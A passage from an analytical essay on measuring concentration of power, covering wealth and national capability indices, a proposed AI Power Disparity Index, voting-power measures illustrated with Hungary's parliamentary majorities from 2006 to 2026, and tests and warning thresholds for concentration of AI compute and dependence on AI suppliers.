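Adding up people's MPIs gives a very different picture from comparing individuals. If 400 people have an MPI of 10,000 each and 100 million people have an MPI of 1, the 400 have 4 million units in total and the others have 100 million. Winters replies that the many would have to organise and stay organised to use their units, whereas a very rich person can act alone. He also thinks wealth gives its owners a shared interest in defending it, and that poverty does nothing similar for the poor. This is a good reason to calculate the ratio per person,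 and it fits what the ocean model shows about one large player facing many small ones. But a per-person index measures power over an unorganised public, and strong unions or parties would change the result.

Winters offers the income tax of the 1920s as evidence. In 1921, Americans making more than $1 million filed tax returns at a tenth of the 1916 rate, while filing by the merely affluent rose by 32% between 1916 and 1925. Congress cut the top rate from above 70% to 25% and moved much of the burden onto the affluent, who were about a hundred times as numerous as the very rich and did not lack education or political skill. Winters attributes this shift to the gap in material power. The top rate then rose to 63% in 1932 and 94% in 1944, which he attributes to the Depression and the war. That explanation is sensible, but it means the ratio predicts who wins only outside such crises. Winters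 also limits his claim to threats against large fortunes. He says the rich are as divided as everybody else on abortion or immigration.

The ratio also excludes influence that owners have without spending anything. Lukes and Haglund argued that governments may look after business because their re-election depends on it. *Making Sense of Oligarchy* (2026), a critical examination of Winters's theory, also ties oligarchic power to capitalism.

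In May 2026 Winters told Democracy Now! that the average member of the Forbes 400, the magazine's list of the richest Americans, had 140,000 times the wealth of the median person. That is nearly five times the 2011 figure of 30,000, but part of the rise comes from a change in the formula. The newer figure divides by the median instead of the average wealth of the bottom 90%, which is higher because fairly prosperous households pull it up.

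### The capabilities of states

Scholars of international relations have long relied on the Composite Index of National Capability. It comes from the Correlates of War project, which David Singer, co-inventor of the CON index of concentration, founded in the 1960s. A state's score is the plain average of its shares of six world totals:

CINC = (population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military spending + military personnel) / 6

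In 2007 the index gave China about 20% of the world's capabilities and the United States about 14%, although few scholars would have called China the stronger power. Going back to the data, as the OECD recommends, helps explain this. China made more than a third of the world's steel and the United States about 7%, so steel alone accounts for nearly five of the almost six percentage points between them. Steel was a reasonable sign of the ability to make weapons in 1910, and the index still uses the same equal weights.

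The political scientist Michael Beckley objected in 2018 that gross totals make poor, populous countries look stronger than they are, because they omit the cost of feeding, policing and protecting the population. For example, a country of 10 million people and a country of one billion might each produce $1 trillion a year. If it takes $800 a year to keep a person alive, the small country has $992 billion left for other purposes and the large one has $200 billion.

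| Measure | Small country compared with large |
|---|---|
| GDP | 1 to 1 |
| GDP left after subsistence | 5 to 1 |
| GDP multiplied by GDP per person | 100 to 1 |

Beckley proposed the product in the last row as a rough correction. Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz have since calculated a surplus measure like the one in the middle row. Both corrections are defensible, but they differ twentyfold here, so agreeing that gross totals are misleading does not settle how large the correction should be.

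Totals also hide how much a country depends on each partner. Abeltino and colleagues point out that when a country goes from dividing its trade between two partners to relying on one, its total can stay the same even though the remaining partner has gained a great deal of power over it.

Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel tested the capability index against the outcomes of military disputes and found that the ratio of two states' scores predicted them barely better than random guessing. A machine-learning model using the same indicators did far better, so averaging the indicators had discarded much of their useful information. Researchers have tested few other power indices this way, because few have a list of outcomes to predict.

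### The AI Power Disparity Index

In 2025 Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, proposed an index for the groups that shape AI. They start from a later version of Dahl's definition, in which one actor's wants affect what another does, in the direction the first one wants. Power is therefore a relation between two actors, and they describe it with a list of six items instead of a single figure:

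(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

Suppose a technology company, A, tries to influence a university, B. The bases are what the company could use, such as money and computing capacity. The means are how it uses them, for instance by funding research or hiring professors. The scope is what it can affect, such as the choice of research topics. The degree, Dahl's M, is how much it changes the probability of a given choice. The last two items are the costs of the attempt to the company and to the university.

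Kim and colleagues define the last of these inconsistently, in one place as B's cost of complying and in another as B's cost of refusing. The two can differ greatly. A government whose tax office runs on one company's models might lose little by giving in to a demand but be ruined by refusing it. The cost of refusing is the better sign of the company's power.

The proposal names four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. Each has power over the other three, which makes 12 relations and 72 items to fill in. Kim and colleagues suggest that the final index might split the technology sector into ten leading actors. That would make 13 actors, 156 relations and 936 items, each of which would still need an indicator.

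They leave nearly all of those choices to a panel of people from industry, universities, government and civil society. The panel would decide:

- how to divide the groups, and which dimensions to describe for each relation;
- which indicators and data to use, and what to do about gaps;
- whether scores are comparable between dimensions and between groups;
- who should publish the index, for whom and how often.

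The panel would use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and answer again until their answers change little. Anonymity matters more than usual because some members would have power over others. An academic whose laboratory depends on a company's money might not contradict that company's representative in a meeting.

Kim and colleagues have completed the handbook's first step and planned the second. Their paper contains no scores, and nobody seems to have calculated any since.

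They provisionally find that the widest gaps lie between the technology sector and everyone else, inferring this from falling hardware costs, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. All three are changes in bases of power, which they describe as inert until someone uses them. Cheaper hardware and widely available models could just as easily strengthen a university or a charity. The finding may be right, but it rests on the kind of evidence that their framework was meant to go beyond.

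The choice of groups also limits what the index could show about concentration. If five AI companies merged into one, the technology sector as a whole might still have the same power over governments, and its scores would not change. The merger would show up only in the version that scores companies separately.

### Metrics for human influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest separate metrics for the economy, culture and politics, instead of one index, to track how much influence people as a whole retain. Data exist for some of these metrics.

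| Area | Suggested metric | Data available |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | Official statistics covering many decades |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, apart from labour and other capital | No official series |
| Economy | Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending without supervision | No general count |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI | Partial counts for some platforms |
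| Culture | Personal relationships between people and AI | Surveys |
| Culture | Ability of AI to persuade people and move them emotionally | Experiments, mostly on persuasion |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Anyone can calculate it from published laws |
| Politics | Role of AI in courts, policy-making and security | Scattered records, and little on security |
| Politics | Effect of democratic procedures on outcomes | Occasional studies, such as Gilens and Page's |

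Most metrics with long records, such as labour's share of income, predate modern AI. Those that concern decisions handed to AI have hardly any data, and companies hold most of what exists. A regulator could ask them for it, for example by requiring large firms to report how much money their AI systems can spend without a person's approval.

Some of the metrics would also change for reasons other than the ones they are meant to track. Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand their own laws. But American tax law already ran to almost 72,000 pages in 2011, which Winters blames on the lawyers and lobbyists of the very rich, who helped to draft it. A rise in complexity could therefore mean that AI systems are writing laws nobody can understand, or that a few wealthy people are getting the laws they want.

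Kulveit and colleagues also describe a process that an average of these metrics would not show. When a government taxes AI companies to support workers whom AI has replaced, people's spending power recovers, but they lose political influence to a state that now controls their income. If the economic score rose by ten points and the political score fell by ten, the average would stay the same.

Two open research questions listed by Kulveit and colleagues come before any of this. One is how to tell AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. The other is where the thresholds lie beyond which people could not recover that influence.

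### One headline number?

Kim and colleagues give two arguments for an overall index. The first is that democracies depend on institutions that spread power, so someone should track whether AI is concentrating it, as V-Dem tracks democracy. The second is that an index draws attention. They credit the Human Development Index, which combines income with health and education, with widening a debate that had focused on economic growth, and they note that AI developers became more transparent on average after researchers began scoring them.

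They also cite the HHI as a success, but it is a poor precedent because it uses one kind of data and one formula, so nobody has to decide how many points of market share equal a point of something else. The transparency scores are a better precedent, but a company can improve its score by publishing more documents, and it has no similar reason to give up power because an index went up.

The OECD takes no side on whether composite indices are a good idea. Supporters think a summary figure can capture something real and is extremely useful for attracting press coverage and, through it, policymakers' attention. Opponents would choose a good set of indicators but not combine them, because they consider any weights arbitrary. The OECD adds that a single figure can hide a serious failing in one dimension.

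The case against using a single number is stronger for power than for most subjects. David Baldwin, on whom Kim and colleagues rely, lists three common mistakes: starting from an incomplete idea of power, measuring it as a single number, and reducing it to resources such as money. His criticism rests on an argument he had made since the 1970s, that political resources do not convert into one another as money does. For example, a country cannot exchange the means to deter a nuclear attack for leadership of the developing world. Whether a resource confers power depends on whom the power is over and in what matter.

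GDP is also a composite, as the OECD points out, but it can add haircuts to lorries because it uses their prices as weights. Those prices come from the choices of millions of people. No market trades vetoes on safety laws for chips, so the weights in an index of power are the builder's opinion. Baldwin's point is convincing for power in general, but much weaker against an index of power over one subject, such as the tax rules for AI companies. There an analyst can ask which resources have actually changed the outcome and weight them accordingly, much as Carroll and Kenkel's model did with disputes.

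If one company leads another in compute, money and access to officials, it ranks higher under any positive weights, whether the index averages or multiplies the scores. An analyst can report such rankings with confidence. For other comparisons, the analyst can publish the separate scores and the range of ranks that reasonable weights produce. The chip owner and the trade association, for example, could each rank first or second depending on the weights.

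## Testing whether a falling share has become concentration

A group whose share has fallen may still be able to block the others, and neither its share nor a composite score shows whether it can. Five tests, done in order, can determine this when there is a written decision rule. Without one, they at least show which part of the answer is a guess.

### Three ways to fall from 10% to 5%

Suppose ten actors each hold 10% of the votes in a body that decides by simple majority, so the HHI is 1,000. The share of one member, Ana, could fall to 5% in several ways. Ten newcomers could join, each with as many votes as an original member. Five members, including Ana, could shrink to 5% each while the other five grow to 15% each. Or another member, Ben, could grow to 55% while the other nine shrink to 5% each.

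| | Start | Ten newcomers | Five grow to 15% | Ben grows to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's share | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| HHI | 1,000 | 500 | 1,250 | 3,250 |
| Ana's Banzhaf measure | 24.6% | 17.6% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Ana's Shapley–Shubik index | 10% | 5% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Fewest members who can pass a decision | 6 of 10 | 11 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Ana's relative decline is the same each time, but her chance of deciding a vote falls a little, a lot or to nothing.

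The case with five growing members is the hardest to judge. Its HHI of 1,250 is only slightly above the starting value and well below the 1,800 at which American merger officials become concerned. Yet those five now hold 75% of the votes, and any four of them can pass a decision. Before, they held exactly half and needed another member's vote to pass anything. Ana still decides about one vote in ten if the five compete with one another, but none if they always agree. The shares are the same in both cases, so an analyst has to find out how the five behave.

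### The step between 49% and 55%

Ben might also grow gradually. Suppose the other nine always split the remaining votes equally.

| Ben's share | HHI | Allies Ben needs | Ben's Shapley–Shubik index | Ben's Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,444 | 3 | 0.4 | 82.0% |
| 40% | 2,000 | 2 | 0.6 | 96.1% |
| 49% | 2,690 | 1 | 0.8 | 99.6% |
| 51% | 2,868 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 55% | 3,250 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

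The HHI rises by about 90 points for each percentage point Ben gains, on both sides of the halfway mark, but he gains the power to exclude the others only when he passes 50%. At 49%, the other nine together hold 51% and can beat him if they all unite. Above 50%, no alliance can beat him, and everyone else's power index is 0.

The Banzhaf measure barely changes when Ben's share passes 50%, because it treats the other nine players' votes as coin flips, and nine coin flips rarely all land the same way. That is reasonable for everyday votes, since Ben almost always gets his way at 49% too. But the nine lose the ability to outvote him together, which they would rarely use but might badly need. Checking the coalitions directly is therefore a better way to tell whether one player can decide alone than reading an index.

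Abe gives a technical reason for the contrast. Shares vary continuously, but a voting game is a list of winning coalitions, and a coalition either wins or doesn't. Abe's measure of concentration does capture the jump in power, rising from 0.24 when Ben has 49% to 1 when he has 51%.

### The five tests

1. **Has the group's share fallen?** Compare the same resource, with the same kind of total, on two dates.
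2. **Has its absolute level fallen?** For money or chips this is the amount, and for votes it is the Banzhaf measure.
3. **Who gained?** The gainers may be newcomers, several existing players or just one.
4. **Can the gainers now decide without the others?** Treat players who act together as one, name the decision, and check whether they would win against everybody else united.
5. **Does the answer survive other player lists and data errors?** Repeat the tests with each plausible list, and with uncertain figures at both ends of their range.

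When a group's share of influence falls, influence has become concentrated if those who gained share can decide alone. Otherwise, the fall is a relative decline.

The inquiry should continue even if the answer to the first test is "no." Suppose Ben buys out five of the original ten members and Ana keeps her 10%. Her share is unchanged, but Ben now has 60% and she can no longer affect anything.

The table shows what each measure can contribute to the first four tests. The fifth applies to all of them.

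| Measure | Share fallen? | Amount fallen? | Who gained? | Can they decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's share on two dates | Yes | No | Yes | Only with a decision rule |
| Each player's amount on two dates | Yes, if the list is complete | Yes | Yes | Only with a decision rule |
| Top-k share | Only for everyone else combined | No | Only if the list names them | Only with a decision rule |
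| HHI, effective number, Gini | No | No | No | No |
| Banzhaf measure | No | Yes, for voting | Yes | Yes, if it equals 1 for the gainers as one player |
| Shapley–Shubik index | Yes, for voting power | No | Yes | Yes, if it equals 1 for the gainers as one player |
| Abe's measure | No | No | No | Yes, if it equals 1, but not who |
| Expert ratings | Roughly | No | Only among groups the question names | Roughly |
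| Composite index | Depends on its parts | Depends on its parts | Yes, by rank | No |

The HHI's row may look harsh for such a popular measure, but calculating the HHI requires a list of shares, and an analyst can answer more of the tests from that list. The HHI is still useful for noticing that a distribution has changed.

### Hungary in 2010

Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members can amend the constitution. After the 2006 election the Socialists had 190 of the 386 seats and Fidesz, the conservative party led by Viktor Orbán, had 164. An amendment needed 258 votes, which no coalition could reach without both parties. Each therefore had a veto and a Banzhaf measure of 1/2 on constitutional questions.

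In April 2010 Fidesz and its small ally KDNP won 52.7% of the votes for party lists and 263 seats, five more than they needed to change the constitution alone.

From 2006 to 2010, the combined share of parties other than Fidesz fell from 58% to 47% of the list vote and from 58% to 32% of the seats. The Socialists' measured power on constitutional votes fell from 1/2 to 0. Fidesz gained 10.7 points of the list vote, but the far-right party Jobbik gained 14.5 points and went from no seats to 47. Those seats gave Jobbik no say over the constitution, because Fidesz could now amend it even if every other party voted against.

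The result depends slightly on whether KDNP, which held 36 of the 263 seats, counts as a separate party. If it does, Fidesz still needed at least one of KDNP, the Socialists or Jobbik, and its Banzhaf measure is 7/8 instead of 1. But Fidesz and KDNP ran on a joint list and governed together, so counting them as one player is more realistic.

An analyst who watched only the concentration of votes would have missed all this.

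| Election | Largest party | Its list vote | Its seats | Seats needed to amend | HHI of list votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Socialists | 43.2% | 190 of 386 | 258 | About 3,700 |
| 2010 | Fidesz | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 258 | About 3,490 |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 133 | About 3,100 |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 133 | About 3,010 |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 | 133 | About 4,350 |

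The HHI of vote shares fell at every election from 2006 to 2018. Two large parties blocked each other in 2006, whereas Fidesz won enough seats to rewrite the constitution alone in 2010, 2014 and 2018. The index passed its 2006 level only in 2022, when Fidesz won such a majority for the fourth time. The HHI of seats rose from about 4,260 to 5,040 in 2010, but it was 4,780 in 2018, and these figures don't show the threshold at which one party can rewrite the constitution alone.

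The step came from the way Hungary turned votes into seats. Under proportional rules, the votes of 2010 would have given Fidesz about 210 of the 386 seats, enough to govern but not to amend the constitution. The votes of 2014 would have given it about 93 of 199, less than an ordinary majority. (People might have voted differently under other rules, so these are only rough guides.)

### What two-thirds majorities did next

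Fidesz used its majority to adopt a new constitution in 2011, rewrite the election law and cut the parliament to 199 seats. In 2014 its vote fell by almost eight points, yet it won exactly the 133 seats it needed for a two-thirds majority. A player that can change the rules can make that power harder to lose. According to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026), Fidesz governed with a two-thirds majority for 14 years in all.

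In *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, the constitutional scholar Wojciech Sadurski (2026) describes those years as a comprehensive destruction of checks and balances, with complete control of public media and broad control of commercial outlets. The tests could not have predicted this in 2010, and would only have shown that nobody in parliament could prevent it.

Voters ended it in April 2026, when Péter Magyar's new Tisza party won 141 seats. Sadurski calls the result a mirror image of 2022, when Fidesz took 67.8% of the seats with about the same share of the vote as Tisza won in 2026. Tisza therefore gets the same result as Fidesz on the fourth test.

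It has used the power quickly. In June parliament set a retroactive eight-year limit for prime ministers, which in effect stops Orbán from returning to the post (Ilona Gizińska, *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, 2026). On 13 July it passed an amendment, by 139 votes to 6, that ended the term of the president, Tamás Sulyok (bne IntelliNews, *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok*, 2026). Fidesz stayed away, but its 52 votes could not have changed the result.

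Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), published before the vote, warned that the plan to remove the president and the head of the constitutional court lacked due process and was reminiscent of the Fidesz era. Others see the plan as an extraordinary remedy for extraordinary damage, and Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026) asks which description fits. Gábor Harangozó (2026) considers the new leaders clearly more democratic than Orbán but thinks it remains open whether they will restrain themselves in the long term.

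One sign of restraint is that Tisza wants to make constitutional majorities harder to win. HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026) reports that the party wants a more proportional electoral system, to remove the risk that one party uses such a majority to concentrate power.

Another is a plan for a new constitution, which the government published for comment in December. Kristóf Molnár (2026), in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, lists who would nominate the 40 members of the body that helps to prepare it:

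| Nominated by | Members |
|---|---|
| The governing party | 10 |
| Law faculties and research institutions | 10 |
| Civil organisations concerned with the rule of law | 7 |
| Opposition parties in parliament | 6 |
| Parties outside parliament | 4 |
| The bar association, the judicial council and the prosecutor general | 3 |

The body has no power to decide, and the government will write the final text, according to Márton Gábor's *Így készül az új alkotmány* (2026). Every nominee's Banzhaf measure on that text is therefore 0, even though power looks widely spread by shares, with the governing party holding only a quarter of the seats. The political scientist Gábor Török still sees self-restraint in the proposal, and he may be right, because a government that consults people it could ignore gives them a chance to object in public. The planned referendum matters more, because if its result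 binds the government, voters become a player who can stop the text.

Hungary is a single case, and a favourable one for the tests, because the law fixes the players, the quota and the number of seats. It still shows that the fourth test finds real power that concentration indices miss. It also shows the need to ask whether others can take that power back, which Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration covers under entrenchment. Hungarians did take it back, but only after 16 years, and under the rules Fidesz had written they did so by giving another party the same power.

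### Applying the tests to AI

AI has no equivalent of the 258 votes. Some of the inputs exist, while others are guesses.

| Test | Inputs that exist | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Has the share fallen? | Estimates of who owns and uses AI chips; revenues; model releases | How many chips are running; people's share of influence as a whole |
| Has the amount fallen? | Outsiders' chips; wages; voting rights | How much influence a chip or a wage brings |
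| Who gained? | Names of the largest companies; shareholdings in listed ones | Who directs the chips inside a company; what unreleased models can do |
| Can they decide alone? | Voting rules inside companies; past export bans | Whether a government or workforce could refuse; whether companies would act together |
| Does the answer survive? | Error ranges for some estimates; figures by company and by country | Mistakes that several estimates share |

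The first three tests are feasible for compute. Epoch AI's estimates show that shares have fallen for everyone outside the five largest chip owners, and those five mostly compete with one another.

The fifth test makes even the shares less certain. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, whereas Epoch AI attributes 71% to those three plus Meta and Oracle. Both figures can be right only if Meta and Oracle own almost no AI compute, which contradicts Epoch's estimate for Meta. Two-thirds is close to the three companies' share of spending on cloud services, so the two sources may be counting different things.

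The choice of quantity also matters for suppliers. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia at 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Stanford HAI puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute at a little over 60%. An analyst needs the sales figure to judge who could withhold the next batch of chips, and the compute figure to see whose chips already run today's systems.

The fourth test depends almost entirely on guesses. In the five-player country, the workers' remaining power depended on whether the state could run without the AI owner's systems. Elections provide a little evidence. Many of the largest donors in the 2026 midterms backed losing candidates, so their money did not let them decide elections alone. There is much less evidence about whether an office or an army could function without its AI supplier.

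*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. An analyst can check all three for a particular system. For a tax office that runs on one company's models, the analyst would ask which official can overrule the model, how many months a change of supplier would take, and who can rewrite the contract. The tax office could answer these questions from its own records, so this evidence is missing mainly because nobody collects it.

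Each of these answers would cover only one office. To conclude that AI owners can decide without everyone else, an analyst would have to show that the same few players hold such positions in many institutions, and that those institutions could not help one another refuse.

### Fixing warning levels in advance

Someone who sets a warning level after seeing the data can pick one that gives the answer they want. In 2010, Hungary's Orbán claimed that a two-thirds majority gave him a mandate for sweeping change. In July 2026, he and his party called an amendment passed by such a majority an unprecedented attack on democracy. A level fixed beforehand, such as "one party can amend the constitution alone", would have applied to both governments.

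The threshold for action should lie below the step, because a player that can decide alone can also vote down the remedy, as Fidesz could after 2010. In Ben's case, the number of allies he needs is a convenient scale. The others might start asking questions when he needs only two allies, at about 40% of the votes, and act when he needs only one. The HHI doesn't provide such a scale, because 2,690 and 2,868 look much the same.

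For AI, levels have to be set for particular decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, but acknowledges that neither has an agreed measure and that the gap provides no universal safety threshold. The gap may widen and still leave an adequate margin, or may already be unsafe without widening. A rule such as "no ministry may depend on a supplier that it could not replace within six months" would be more practical. The choice of six months would be a judgment, but an official could check whether a ministry met the limit.

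Errors in the data cause false alarms. Suppose the alarm level is a 50% share, a company's true share is 45%, and the estimate has a standard error of four points. One estimate will exceed the level about 11% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one of four quarterly estimates will do so 36% of the time. Requiring two readings in a row above the level cuts the chance of a false alarm during the year to 3%, but it delays a genuine alarm by a quarter. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which is growth of about a third per quarter. If every estimate rests on the same mistaken assumption, waiting for a second reading doesn't help.

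False alarms can also outnumber real ones when real cases are rare. Suppose a regulator watches 100 companies, two of which can now decide something important alone. A test of shares that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag about 12 companies, ten of them wrongly. If the regulator then asked those companies' customers and rivals whether they could refuse a demand, and this second test was equally accurate, fewer than three companies would remain on average, and most of them would be real cases. This is a good reason to do the easier tests first and the fourth test only where they raise a concern. However, a test of Ana's share would not flag a case like Ben's purchase of five other members, so the regulator should also watch the largest players directly.

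How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a company only has to explain who can still refuse its requests, it is worth asking for ten needless explanations to catch one concentration that might be irreversible. If an alarm breaks up the company or halts its work, the same error rate would be hard to defend. A company could also evade a published level by stopping at 49% and relying on a loyal partner for the rest. The level should therefore apply to groups of players who act together, and identifying those groups again requires evidence about behaviour.

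Hungary's new government shows why a regulator has to define a false alarm before issuing a warning. A warning about the power Tisza gained with its 141 seats was correct on election night, but it is too early to judge a warning that Tisza would abuse that power. Magyar expects the new constitution to take about a year and says the next election, due in 2030, will be held under new rules. Anyone can then check whether 53% of the vote would still be enough for a party to change the constitution alone.
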